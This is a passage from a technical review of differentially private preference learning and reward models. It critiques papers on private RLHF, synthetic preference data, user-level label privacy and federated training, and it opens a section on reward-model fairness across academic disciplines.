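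Three language models judged 400 answers and gave the private chatbot an average of 2.86, against 2.48 for private fine-tuning alone and 2.40 for non-private fine-tuning. That suggests PPO still helps under privacy. The comparison didn't include a non-private PPO model, so it doesn't show how privacy affected the chatbot's scores. Bhujel also reports fewer hallucinations, but the numbers are small. Out of 500 answers, 7 from the private chatbot contained a hallucination, compared with 13 after private fine-tuning and 4 from non-private PPO.

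Privacy hurt performance more clearly on a test of biomedical research questions. Non-private PPO answered 63.6% correctly, while the private chatbots scored between 53.6% and 55.2%, no better than the original model. The private model with the loosest privacy budget got 95% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and 5% when it was "no". This bias was even stronger in the original model, which scored 100% and 0.6%. The privacy noise therefore more likely prevented training from correcting the bias than caused it, though Bhujel attributes the bias to the noise.

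The attacks in the study provide little evidence about whether the noise protected anyone. Six membership inference attacks did little better than chance against any of the models. Five did slightly better against the non-private models, with AUROCs of up to 0.55, compared with at most about 0.52 against the private ones. The sixth did slightly better against the private models. None of the models reproduced any of the 25 secret strings that Bhujel planted in the training data.

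The stated privacy budgets also appear too low. Bhujel writes that the total $\varepsilon$ is the sum over the three stages, but the accounting for the model with a stated total of 7 gives each stage a budget of 7, which adds up to 21. Parallel composition can't justify the lower figure because all three stages draw on the same conversations. Tighter accounting would bring the total below 21, but not down to 7. The worst-case factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1,100 at $\varepsilon = 7$ and more than a billion at $\varepsilon = 21$. The strictest model, labelled $\varepsilon = 1$, has a summed total of 3, which is still a meaningful guarantee.

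A developer with one private dataset can therefore split either the privacy budget or the records across the three stages. Under simple addition, a total budget of 3 allows $\varepsilon = 1$ for each stage, the level at which private PPO made all of Wu and colleagues' summarisers worse. Dividing the records lets each stage use the full budget, but on only about a third of the data. With fewer records, each person appears more often in batches of the same size, so each step needs more noise for the same $\varepsilon$. Using public data for fine-tuning or public prompts for PPO would remove a private stage.

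## Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun, in a paper from March 2026, add noise only when fitting the reward model, so they can use the whole privacy budget and all the preference records there instead of dividing them between stages. They then derive the policy from the reward model without using the records again. This second step is post-processing, so the policy has the same $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee as the reward model. The guarantee covers whole preference records, including the prompts.

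### From the reward model to an answer

The method needs a reference policy, such as a public chat model, that was not trained on the private data. The developer can then use the private reward model $\tilde r$ in two ways.

If there are few possible answers, as when a shop's recommender chooses among fifty products, the developer can put $\tilde r$ into the closed-form solution of the training objective and compute the best policy exactly. A language model has far too many possible answers for this, so Cho and Sun use best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one that $\tilde r$ scores highest. Noise in the reward model can lead to a poor choice among these answers but doesn't change the answers themselves, whereas noise in a policy's own parameters can make all its answers worse. Best-of-N takes more computation, since the system generates $N$ answers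 for each one it returns. It also can't return an answer that the reference policy would almost never write. The candidates can come from several public models, with the private reward model used to choose among them.

Making only the reward model private doesn't protect private text that the policy learns from. Zhao and colleagues point out that the design cannot apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the confidential data are the problems the policy trains on and there is no reward model to make private. The design also doesn't protect private PPO prompts or supervised fine-tuning examples in ordinary feedback training.

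### Why clipping matters less

Cho and Sun freeze the language model and train only a linear layer on top of it. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the list of features that the frozen model computes for a prompt and answer, scaled so that its length is at most $L$. The score is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and the gradient for one record is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The first factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, which lies between 0 and 1. The second is the difference between two vectors of length at most $L$, so its length is at most $2L$. If the developer sets the clipping cap at $2L$, clipping never changes a gradient. The only remaining distortion is the noise.

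Policy gradients usually have no such limit, which Cho and Sun trace to answers whose probability is close to zero. However, whether a limit exists depends more on the type of model than on whether it is a reward model or a policy. Suppose a policy is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$, with only $\theta$ to learn. The normalising constant then cancels in the DPO gradient, which has length at most $2\beta L$. By contrast, a reward model with all its layers in training has no known limit. The reward model's advantage is instead that a single linear layer can still rank answers usefully, whereas sampling text from the equivalent policy would require the constant $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute.

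### How much data the theory requires

Cho and Sun prove a bound on the suboptimality gap of the closed-form policy. With $d$ features and $n$ records, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The first term is the error from having limited data, and the second is the extra error from privacy. The proof has three steps:

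1. The gap is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error of the reward. Errors enter as squares because of the KL penalty, as in the analysis of private labels.
2. The squared error splits into a part due to sampling, of order $d/n$, and a part due to the noise.
3. DP-SGD brings the training loss to within about $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ of its minimum. The loss curves upwards in every direction, so parameters with nearly minimal loss must be close to the best ones.

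The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the frozen features, and that the reference policy gives reasonable probability to every answer that a better policy would favour. It doesn't cover best-of-N.

Dividing the second term by the first gives $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$, so the privacy error dominates only when $n$ is below $1/\varepsilon^2$. This threshold is one record at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 100 records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 32,000 records, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.006 for privacy to be the main source of error. Taken literally, the formula implies that privacy adds almost no error at any privacy budget developers use.

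The constants it leaves out make this too optimistic. One of them is $\lambda$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $v v^\top$, where $v$ is the feature difference between the two answers in a record. It measures how much the records reveal about the direction in which they vary least. The $d$ eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of $v$, which is at most $4L^2$, so the smallest is at most $4L^2/d$. The proof divides the sampling term by $\lambda$ and the privacy term by $\lambda^2$. Even in the best case, when the features vary equally in every direction, the bound is therefore of order

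$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{d^2}{n}+\frac{d^3}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

These terms depend on $d$, $n$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the squares of the error terms that Chowdhury and colleagues obtained for a trusted collector of labels. On this reading, the privacy error dominates when $n$ is below about $d/\varepsilon^2$. For a model with 2,048 features, that is about 2,000 records at $\varepsilon = 1$, 8,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 200,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With a large dataset and a moderate privacy budget, the loss from privacy is tolerable but not negligible. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes $\lambda$ smaller and the guarantee weaker. The actual loss may be smaller than the guaranteed bound, though, because the proof assumes that every parameter error affects the reward as much as possible.

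### What no private method can avoid

Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound, which applies to every differentially private method. For a fixed KL penalty and $\varepsilon$ up to 1, the worst-case gap is at least of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

$$\frac{d}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\cdot\min\left(1,\;\frac{d}{n\varepsilon}\right)$$

The proof compares two worlds with $d$ equally common prompts, identical except that a different answer is better for one of the prompts. Only about $n/d$ of the records concern that prompt, and privacy limits how much they can influence the policy, so no private method can reliably distinguish the worlds if the reward difference is below about $d/(n\varepsilon)$. The loss from a mistake is proportional to the square of the reward difference when the difference is small, and to the difference itself when it is large. The privacy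 part of the bound is therefore $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for small differences and $1/(n\varepsilon)$ for large ones.

Comparing this with the first upper bound gives three cases:

- With more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, both bounds are of order $d/n$ and privacy makes no difference to the rate.
- With between $d/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, both are of order $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$. Privacy dominates, and Cho and Sun conclude that their method is as good as possible.
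- With fewer records than either threshold, the upper bound is larger than the lower one, and they do not claim that the method is optimal.

The middle case can occur only if $d/\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below about $1/d$. That threshold is 0.14 for a problem with 7 features and 0.0005 for one with 2,048. Cho and Sun's experiments use budgets from 0.5 to 2, so none of them tests this case. For any $\varepsilon$ above $1/d$, the lower bound reduces to $d/n$, which is the rate for learning without privacy. It therefore doesn't show that privacy makes learning harder at the budgets people use.

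The two bounds also apply to different sets of problems, even though their formulas agree. The upper bound requires $\lambda$ to be positive, but in the two imagined worlds used for the lower bound, the features vary in only one direction, so $\lambda$ is zero.

### Tests with a known reward

Cho and Sun first tested the method on small artificial problems, where they knew the true reward and could calculate the gap exactly. They compared it with private DPO and with a two-stage method that trains a private reward model on half of the records and a private policy on the other half. The policy stage used a simplified variant of PPO that trained on the recorded pairs without sampling new answers.

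With 7 features, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 2$), the average gap at 1,000 records was 0.024 for the decoupled method, 0.059 for the two-stage method and 0.270 for private DPO. The reference policy's gap was about 0.056, so the two-stage method gained nothing from the data. Private DPO ended up nearly five times as far from the best policy as the reference policy.

With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) and only 100 records, private DPO had the smaller gap, 0.176 against 0.323 for the decoupled method. With 1,000 records, the decoupled method was ahead again, at 0.070 against 0.093. At $\beta = 1$ and 1,000 records, the two methods were about equal. The closed-form solution helps to explain this pattern, because errors in the reward have a larger effect when the penalty is weaker.

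Cho and Sun also counted how often each method produced a policy worse than the reference policy, over 30 runs:

| $\beta$ | Records | Decoupled | Private DPO | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

They describe the reward model as a buffer between the noise and the policy. It worked that way with 1,000 records, but with 100 records the decoupled method usually produced a policy worse than the reference policy.

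The comparison at $\beta = 2$ is also somewhat unfair to the other two methods. Both used a clipping cap of $2L$, but a separate test showed that they did better with a cap of $L$, because a lower cap needs less noise.

### The language-model experiment

The larger experiment used Gemma-2B, a small chat model from Google, with 32,000 training pairs and 8,000 test pairs from Anthropic's conversations. The reward model had 2,049 trainable parameters, while the private policies, which used LoRA, had 102,400. The table shows how often each method ranked the two answers in a test pair correctly, averaged over three runs.

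| Method | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Two-stage policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The reward model looks clearly better, but Cho and Sun scored the methods differently. For the reward model, they compared the scores of the two answers. For the policies, they compared the total log-probability of each answer, which falls with every extra word and so favours short answers. This total also depends heavily on how probable each answer was under Gemma before any private training. DPO's measure of preference instead divides the policy's probability by the reference policy's. A policy could have learned a good deal by that measure and still have scored close to 50% in this test. The results don't include Gemma's score before private training, which would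 have been a useful comparison.

Cho and Sun also don't include a reward model trained without noise, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost to privacy. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point as $\varepsilon$ went from 0.5 to 2. They take this as a sign that the frozen features limit accuracy more than the noise does. This is plausible, and one run without noise would test it.

The experiment also did not follow the theory on clipping. It capped gradient length at 1, which leaves every gradient unchanged only if the feature vectors have length at most 0.5. Cho and Sun do not mention scaling the vectors down that far, and a vector of 2,048 numbers of typical size 1 has a length of about 45. Clipping therefore probably affected most records.

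Ranking recorded pairs is also only an indirect measure of the quality of the answers users receive. Cho and Sun show generated answers for a single prompt, a request for the phone number of a company's chief executive. The system returned an invented number when it had 2 or 4 candidate answers to choose from, but with 8, 16 or 32 it declined, as the annotator had preferred. Having more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is a refusal, and the reward model then picked it. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, and nobody has yet compared answers from the decoupled method with answers from private DPO or private PPO.

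### Adding the noise to the scores

More candidates can also make best-of-N worse, because the reward model often overrates the highest-scoring answer. *Privacy Without Regret*, from August 2026, addresses this with privacy noise. It trains the reward model without noise and adds noise each time the model scores a set of candidates.

Suppose that changing one person's data can change any score by at most $\Delta_r$. The method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution with scale $2\Delta_r/\varepsilon$ to each score and returns the candidate with the highest total, which makes the choice $\varepsilon$-differentially private. With enough candidates, the choice also has the same distribution as an answer from the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 2\Delta_r/\varepsilon$. The noise therefore has the same effect as the penalty, which the developer wanted anyway to guard against errors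 in the reward. In one example, with a typical reward error of 0.35 and $\Delta_r = 0.1$, the noise needed for privacy is no more than the ideal amount for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.8.

The guarantee relies on a proven value of $\Delta_r$, which is hard to obtain for a deep network trained in the usual way. Each answer also uses up some of the privacy budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ per answer, 1,000 answers add up to $\varepsilon = 800$ under simple composition. A second algorithm in the paper uses less of the budget when it accepts a candidate early, but the total still grows with use. Cho and Sun's reward model can rank any number of answers without further privacy loss, and the developer can publish it.

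Adding Gumbel noise to the scores of an already private reward model makes best-of-N approximate the closed-form policy without further privacy loss. The approximation needs very many candidates when $\beta$ is small compared with the range of rewards.

### Training on private preferences about public prompts

A developer can avoid the running cost of best-of-N by ranking answers in advance and training a policy on the results. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this with a method called DPPrefSyn, published in May 2026. It uses private reward models to produce a new set of preference records that contains nobody's prompts:

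1. A public embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a vector of about 1,000 numbers. The method subtracts the rejected answer's vector from the chosen one's. A private form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then reduces the result to 20 numbers.
2. A private clustering algorithm sorts the records into five groups in which these differences point in similar directions. The idea is that people with similar tastes will produce similar differences.
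3. DP-SGD fits a linear reward model to each group.
4. A public chat model writes five answers to each of thousands of public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses its reward model to find the best and worst answers. It discards the pair if their scores are too close.

When the total $\varepsilon$ is 4, the first two steps use 0.5 each and the reward models use the remaining 3. The developer can then train any model on the new records, by any method and without adding noise.

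Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on these records and, for comparison, on the real ones with DP-SGD. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer beat the preferred answer in the test data, and the table gives the win rates at $\varepsilon = 2$.

| Dataset | Before training | Real data, fine-tuning | Real data, then DPO | Synthetic data, fine-tuning | Synthetic data, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
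| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
| Anthropic conversations | 12.1% | 31.5% | 37.0% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| Reddit summaries | 11.6% | 22.6% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |

The synthetic records also beat real records used without noise, which gave 8.2%, 38.7% and 64.5% after DPO, so avoiding noise can't be the only reason they do better. Gao and Yang attribute much of the advantage to the chat model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama, which writes better answers than those in the datasets. Pythia learns to imitate these answers during supervised fine-tuning. On Anthropic's conversations, this step accounts for 43 of the 44 points gained.

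This makes it hard to tell how much the private preferences contribute. They could help at the fine-tuning stage, because the private reward models select the answers that Pythia is trained to imitate. Comparison with a version that selected among the five answers at random would measure this effect, but Gao and Yang do not report one. Their results suggest that the selection matters little on Anthropic's conversations, where the win rate after fine-tuning was 54.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 56.0% without noise. The Reddit summaries give better evidence that the preferences matter, because DPO added 5.6 points there at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 9.7 points without noise. The model therefore learned something from the ranking, and privacy removed part of the benefit.

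Gao and Yang ran two checks on OpenAssistant at $\varepsilon = 4$, where DPPrefSyn scored 11.9% and private training on real data scored 6.1%. When they gave the private training answers from the same Llama model that DPPrefSyn uses, its score rose to 9.5%. When they gave DPPrefSyn the OpenAssistant prompts instead of its larger public set, its score fell to 10.4%. They conclude from each check that DPPrefSyn still leads. But the two new scores are the ones for which both methods use the same prompts and the same model to write answers, and they differ by less than one point, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

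The choice of chat model had a much larger effect. When a newer model, Qwen-3-4B, was trained on synthetic data, its win rate was 86.5% if Qwen's own instruction-tuned version wrote the answers and 51.7% if Llama-3-8B wrote them. Private training on real data gave 54.9%. Synthetic data with Llama's answers also did worse than private training for training Llama-3-8B itself (42.3% against 45.8%). DPPrefSyn may well be the most practical option for a developer with a good public chat model, but most of what the new model learns may come from that chat model.

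Gao and Yang's experiments do support using simple reward models. On Anthropic's conversations, a linear model ranked 66% of test pairs correctly, compared with 62% for a GPT-2 reward model with all its layers trained. The linear model's score is also well above the 59% in Cho and Sun's test. But Gao and Yang used different features, had five times as many records, and do not give a privacy budget for their comparison, so the gap between the two papers' results can't show how much accuracy Cho and Sun lost to noise.

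### How private the synthetic data are

Gao and Yang also attacked the trained models with PREMIA, the membership inference attack on preference data. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.70, depending on the model, for private training on real data at $\varepsilon = 4$. It was about 0.51, close to guessing, for DPPrefSyn, but it was just as low when they generated the synthetic data without any noise. The policy never trains on the private records, so PREMIA has little to detect. The result therefore shows the benefit of keeping those records away from the policy, but not whether the noise adds protection.

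The privacy proof covers the use of private data in the principal component analysis, the clustering and the training of the reward models. However, the method also uses the exact number of records in each group to discard small groups and to decide how often to use each reward model, and the privacy budget doesn't cover these counts. Adding noise to the counts would fix this with little loss of accuracy, because one record can change a count by only 1 and each group in the OpenAssistant experiment has at least 1,500 records.

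The other weakness is that Gao and Yang set $\delta$ to $1/n$, which is too large for the guarantee to rule out publishing a whole record. DPPrefSyn does not publish whole records, but a much smaller $\delta$ would require somewhat more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

DPPrefSyn also needs public prompts that resemble the ones users will write. Gao and Yang argue that people's tastes stay the same from one prompt to another, so preferences learned on private prompts should carry over to public ones. This is reasonable for tone or level of detail, but less certain for a hospital whose patients ask about rare conditions that hardly appear in public data. Zhao and colleagues describe training a text generator with differential privacy and using it to write synthetic prompts. This would give the hospital more suitable prompts but would bring back a second stage that needs noise and a share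 of the privacy budget.

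## Protecting people who give many judgements

Cho and Sun's private reward model limits what anyone can learn from one preference record, and randomised response does the same for one label. Neither adequately protects a person who supplies hundreds. Under simple composition, 100 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each can add up to $\varepsilon = 10$ for the annotator. Changing all 100 labels could then make an outcome up to 22,000 times as likely, compared with 1.1 times for changing one.

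The worst case is rare, but private information also leaks in ordinary cases. Suppose an annotator's politics decide all 100 of their choices, and each randomised label is correct 52.5% of the time. An observer learns almost nothing from one label, but by tallying all 100 can guess the annotator's politics correctly about 69% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this rises to 94%.

Professional annotators often give many judgements each. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries by worker. All 92,858 comparisons came from 53 workers, one of whom made 12,985.

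### Treating the whole person as the unit

Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF for this problem in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They assume that $n$ people each give $m$ labels. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one person's labels, up to all $m$ of them, and the usual $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ bound must hold for every such pair. The prompts and answers are public, so this is user-level label privacy, which protects only the labels.

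The simplest way to meet this definition is to randomise each label with a budget of $\varepsilon/m$, but this wastes much of the data. With 1,800 people, 50 labels each and $\varepsilon = 3$, each label gets a budget of 0.06 and has a 48.5% chance of being flipped. The 90,000 labels are then worth about as much as 80 unrandomised ones. Keeping only one label from each person and randomising it with the full budget of 3 would be better, since those 1,800 labels would be worth nearly 1,500 unrandomised ones.

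### How AUP-RLHF limits one person's influence

AUP-RLHF collects the true labels centrally and adds noise during training. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of people, and average the reward model's gradient over each person's labels.
2. Check that these averages are close together. A typical person's average has to lie within a distance $\tau$ of about four fifths of the batch. The check itself includes noise, and training stops if it fails.
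3. Remove outliers. The method always keeps a person whose average lies within $2\tau$ of at least two thirds of the batch, and always drops one for whom this is true of less than half. In between, it decides at random.
4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise proportional to $\tau$, and update the model.

A simpler alternative, user-wise DP-SGD, clips each person's average gradient to a fixed length $C$ and adds noise proportional to $C$. AUP-RLHF can add less noise because its noise depends on how much people's average gradients differ, not on how long they are. If everyone's labels follow the same underlying preferences, averaging over $m$ labels per person brings these gradients closer together, and $\tau$ can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

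If a minority has very different tastes from everyone else, its members may fail the outlier test and be dropped from the update. Dropping them protects their privacy well, but the reward model then learns nothing from them.

### What the theory promises

The table compares the error in a linear reward model's $d$ parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms. It assumes that the features vary about equally in every direction. The first row applies when $\varepsilon/m$ is small.

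| | Error |
|---|---|
| Randomised response, with $\varepsilon/m$ for each label | $\dfrac{d\sqrt m}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}$ |
| AUP-RLHF | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt{mn}}+\dfrac{d\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt m}$ |
| Lower bound for any method | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt{mn}}+\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt m}$ |

As each person gives more labels, the error grows under randomised response but shrinks under AUP-RLHF. For 1,800 people with 50 labels each and 1,000 features, AUP-RLHF's privacy error is about 67 times smaller than that of randomised response. AUP-RLHF's error is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of $d$, the same gap that remains in Chowdhury and colleagues' results for a trusted collector of single labels.

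The comparison is somewhat unfair to randomised response, because AUP-RLHF's guarantee allows a small $\delta$ and the simple split of the budget does not. With a $\delta$ and tighter accounting, the budget for each label shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$. The error of randomised response then stays roughly constant as $m$ grows, so extra labels from the same people still don't reduce it.

The error added by protecting privacy falls in proportion to the number of people, but only with the square root of the number of labels each person gives. Large annotation teams are therefore much easier to protect than small ones. In the Reddit data, one of the 53 workers supplied 14% of the comparisons, and no method can hide a share that large without losing much of the information in the data.

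### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, at $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. They trained only the last layer of each reward model, then used PPO. The baselines were randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD, and ordinary DP-SGD with its privacy budget divided to cover all of one person's judgements.

The first task was to write positive film reviews, using 10 labels from each of 2,500 users. When a separate public sentiment model scored the reviews, AUP-RLHF earned a higher reward than the other private methods at the same distance from the reference policy.

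On Reddit summaries, with 1,800 users and 50 labels each, AUP-RLHF again performed best. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method won less than half the time, so the private feedback apparently made the summaries worse. With Gemma-2-2B, AUP-RLHF's win rate rose from 39% at $\varepsilon = 3$ to 63% at $\varepsilon = 8$, so it improved on the fine-tuned model only under the weaker privacy guarantee.

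The users also can't have been the real annotators, since only 53 people made the comparisons. They were presumably artificial groups of records. If the grouping was random, the groups would resemble one another much more than real people do, which is the easiest case for a method that depends on people being alike.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the noise that two of the methods add on the Reddit data:

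| $\varepsilon$ | AUP-RLHF, 5 labels each | User-wise DP-SGD, 5 labels each | AUP-RLHF, 50 labels each | User-wise DP-SGD, 50 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 1.101 | 2.429 | 2.402 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.726 | 0.461 | 1.182 |
| 8 | 0.086 | 0.531 | 0.189 | 0.750 |

The total number of labels is fixed, so when each person gives more labels there are fewer people, and the noise rises. The paper concludes that AUP-RLHF always needs less noise, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ with 50 labels per person it needs slightly more. Its advantage also narrows as people give more labels, whereas the theory suggests it should widen.

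Later work has mostly protected units of data smaller than a person's full set of judgements. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, from August 2026, still lists user-level privacy as future work.

### Answers combined from a group

In survey data, one label may summarise the answers of many people, so it is less obvious whom a guarantee protects. Qi and colleagues, in their study of the World Values Survey, combined a group's answers to each of 94 questions into a single label, usually the median. A language model rewrote each question 20 times, which gave 1,500 training records and 380 test records. They then trained models to predict the group's answer, using three established mechanisms:

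- Randomised response sometimes replaces the group's label with another of the possible answers, chosen at random.
- The exponential mechanism replaces the median. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon c/2}$, where $c$ is the number of respondents who chose that answer.
- DP-SGD leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the gradients.

The formal guarantee covers one combined label in one training record, not a respondent or even the group's answer to one question, which appears in 20 records. Qi and colleagues apply randomised response to each record separately, so under simple composition the privacy budget for the group's answer is $20\varepsilon$. With four possible answers and $\varepsilon = 1$, a single record shows the true label 48% of the time, but the most common label among the 20 copies is correct about 90% of the time.

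One respondent could change the median on every question, so a respondent's worst-case total is higher still. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the budget multiplies in this way, but argue that the practical difference is limited because the records contain no identities. However, differential privacy exists because removing identities is not enough. The exponential mechanism protects a different unit, one respondent's answer to one question, so the same $\varepsilon$ does not mean the same protection across the three mechanisms.

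With Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest average error for randomised response over all privacy budgets was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.092 without privacy. This was at $\varepsilon = 16$, where randomised response almost certainly flips none of the 1,500 labels. The exponential mechanism did best at $\varepsilon = 32$ (0.129) and DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 513$ (0.145), and these budgets offer no meaningful guarantee either.

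A second test, on public opinion data from many countries, is more informative. It measured how closely the model's answers matched the spread of human answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy protection. With randomised response, it reached 0.836 at $\varepsilon = 5$ but only 0.748 at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the stronger protection of each label removed more than half of the improvement.

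### Leaving the data on people's devices

Federated learning avoids collecting the records. A server sends a model to phones, hospitals or other participants, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the updated parameters. The server averages these into a new model and repeats the process.

Wu, Liu and colleagues used this approach in FedBis, a system that trains a model to pick the better of two answers. In their summarisation test, each of the 53 workers acted as a client. Training took 500 rounds, with five workers in each. The server then used the model to label pairs of answers to its own prompts, and trained a policy on the labelled pairs with DPO. As in Cho and Sun's design, the policy was never trained directly on the private records.

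With Gemma-2B as the policy, an automated judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 67% of the time before this training and up to 87% afterwards. Federated DPO, which trains the policy directly on each client's records, scored only 49%. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the clients' recorded answers and the policy's own writing. They did not train the same model on pooled data, so it is unknown how much keeping the data apart lowers the score.

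Some papers present federated learning as a privacy measure in itself. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) calls it a privacy-preserving alternative to central collection. Other federated methods, such as the one in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), aim mainly to serve people with different tastes. However, the updates depend on the private text, and federated learning alone does not limit how much they reveal. *SOMP* (2026) explains that a server that follows the rules but inspects what it receives can reconstruct training data from shared gradients. An earlier attack, DAGER, recovers whole batches of text exactly.

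Sharing only small LoRA updates does not solve the problem. The DAGER attack fails on them when the text has more tokens than the rank of the LoRA matrices, which is typically between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (2026) gets past this limit by combining gradients from several layers, although the attacker must also design the pretrained model and tamper with the LoRA matrices. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) tests an attack on a federated method for models that handle images and text. The attack failed to recover recognisable images from the shared updates, but a stronger one might succeed.

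Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024) propose in *FedRLHF* that clients share only policy updates, and acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees would need differential privacy as well. The finished model can also leak private information, however carefully the clients handled their updates.

### Adding differential privacy to federated training

In a common design, each client limits its update to a maximum length $C$, adds random noise, and encrypts the result with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of all the updates. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) describes secure aggregation as common practice in this setting. Secure aggregation alone hides which client sent which update, but doesn't limit what can be learned from the sum.

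NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that each participant can add a small amount of noise, as long as the combined noise is large enough. With 1,000 participants, each needs to add noise with only about 3% of the total's standard deviation, because the variances of independent noise add up. If half of them add no noise, the total's standard deviation falls by about 30% and the privacy guarantee weakens.

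This design protects a client's whole contribution, which gives user-level privacy if each client is one person's phone. If each client is a hospital, the noise has to hide all of the hospital's patients at once, and it must be very large relative to the average update when only a few hospitals take part. The same problem would arise in FedBis's summarisation test. Noise that can hide one of five workers is 200 times as large, relative to the average update, as noise that can hide one of 1,000.

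Research on private federated preference learning has only begun. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, describe work on the trade-off between privacy and performance in federated DPO as early. They tested the trade-off with 120 preference pairs, five clients and a model of 16 million parameters, and found that performance rose and fell erratically as the noise changed. They set the noise to give the stated $\varepsilon$ for a single release, but training took 50 rounds, so by simple addition a stated budget of 0.5 becomes at least 25.

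### Private statistics and private feedback

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft use local differential privacy to collect telemetry, which is data about how people use software. In this form, each device randomises its own report.

Collecting telemetry is different from training a reward model on people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, so a privacy guarantee for telemetry does not extend to those ratings, the prompts behind them or a model trained on either. Anyone offering a guarantee for product feedback would also have to state whether it covers one rating, one day of ratings or everything a person ever submits.

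## How reward models treat different groups

Privacy methods limit what a reward model reveals about people, but they don't ensure that it serves them well. A reward model can give lower average scores to text associated with a group, predict the group's preferences less accurately, or score an answer lower because it uses the group's way of writing. These problems can occur separately. For example, if a model scores every answer to economists' questions two points too low, the average score is unfair to economists, but the model may still rank the answers correctly.

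### Lower average scores

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, built a benchmark for differences in average scores. Let $R_a$ be a reward model's average score for the prompts and answers of group $a$. If the answers are equally good in every group, the benchmark requires, for any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$|R_a-R_b|\le\tau$$

This is demographic parity with a tolerance of $\tau$. Many other fairness tests change "he" to "she" in a prompt and check whether the output changes. Song and colleagues argue that these tests miss real differences, because people in different groups ask different questions and rarely mention their group.

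To compare groups on different prompts, Song and colleagues needed answers of similar quality. They took papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, and scored each abstract as the answer to a request to write an abstract for the paper's title. The groups are eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science, with 2,000 papers each. They treat the disciplines as occupational groups, so the results don't cover sex, race or religion.

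All eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to papers from different disciplines. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed. But with 16,000 papers, even small differences are statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that a paper's discipline explains between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

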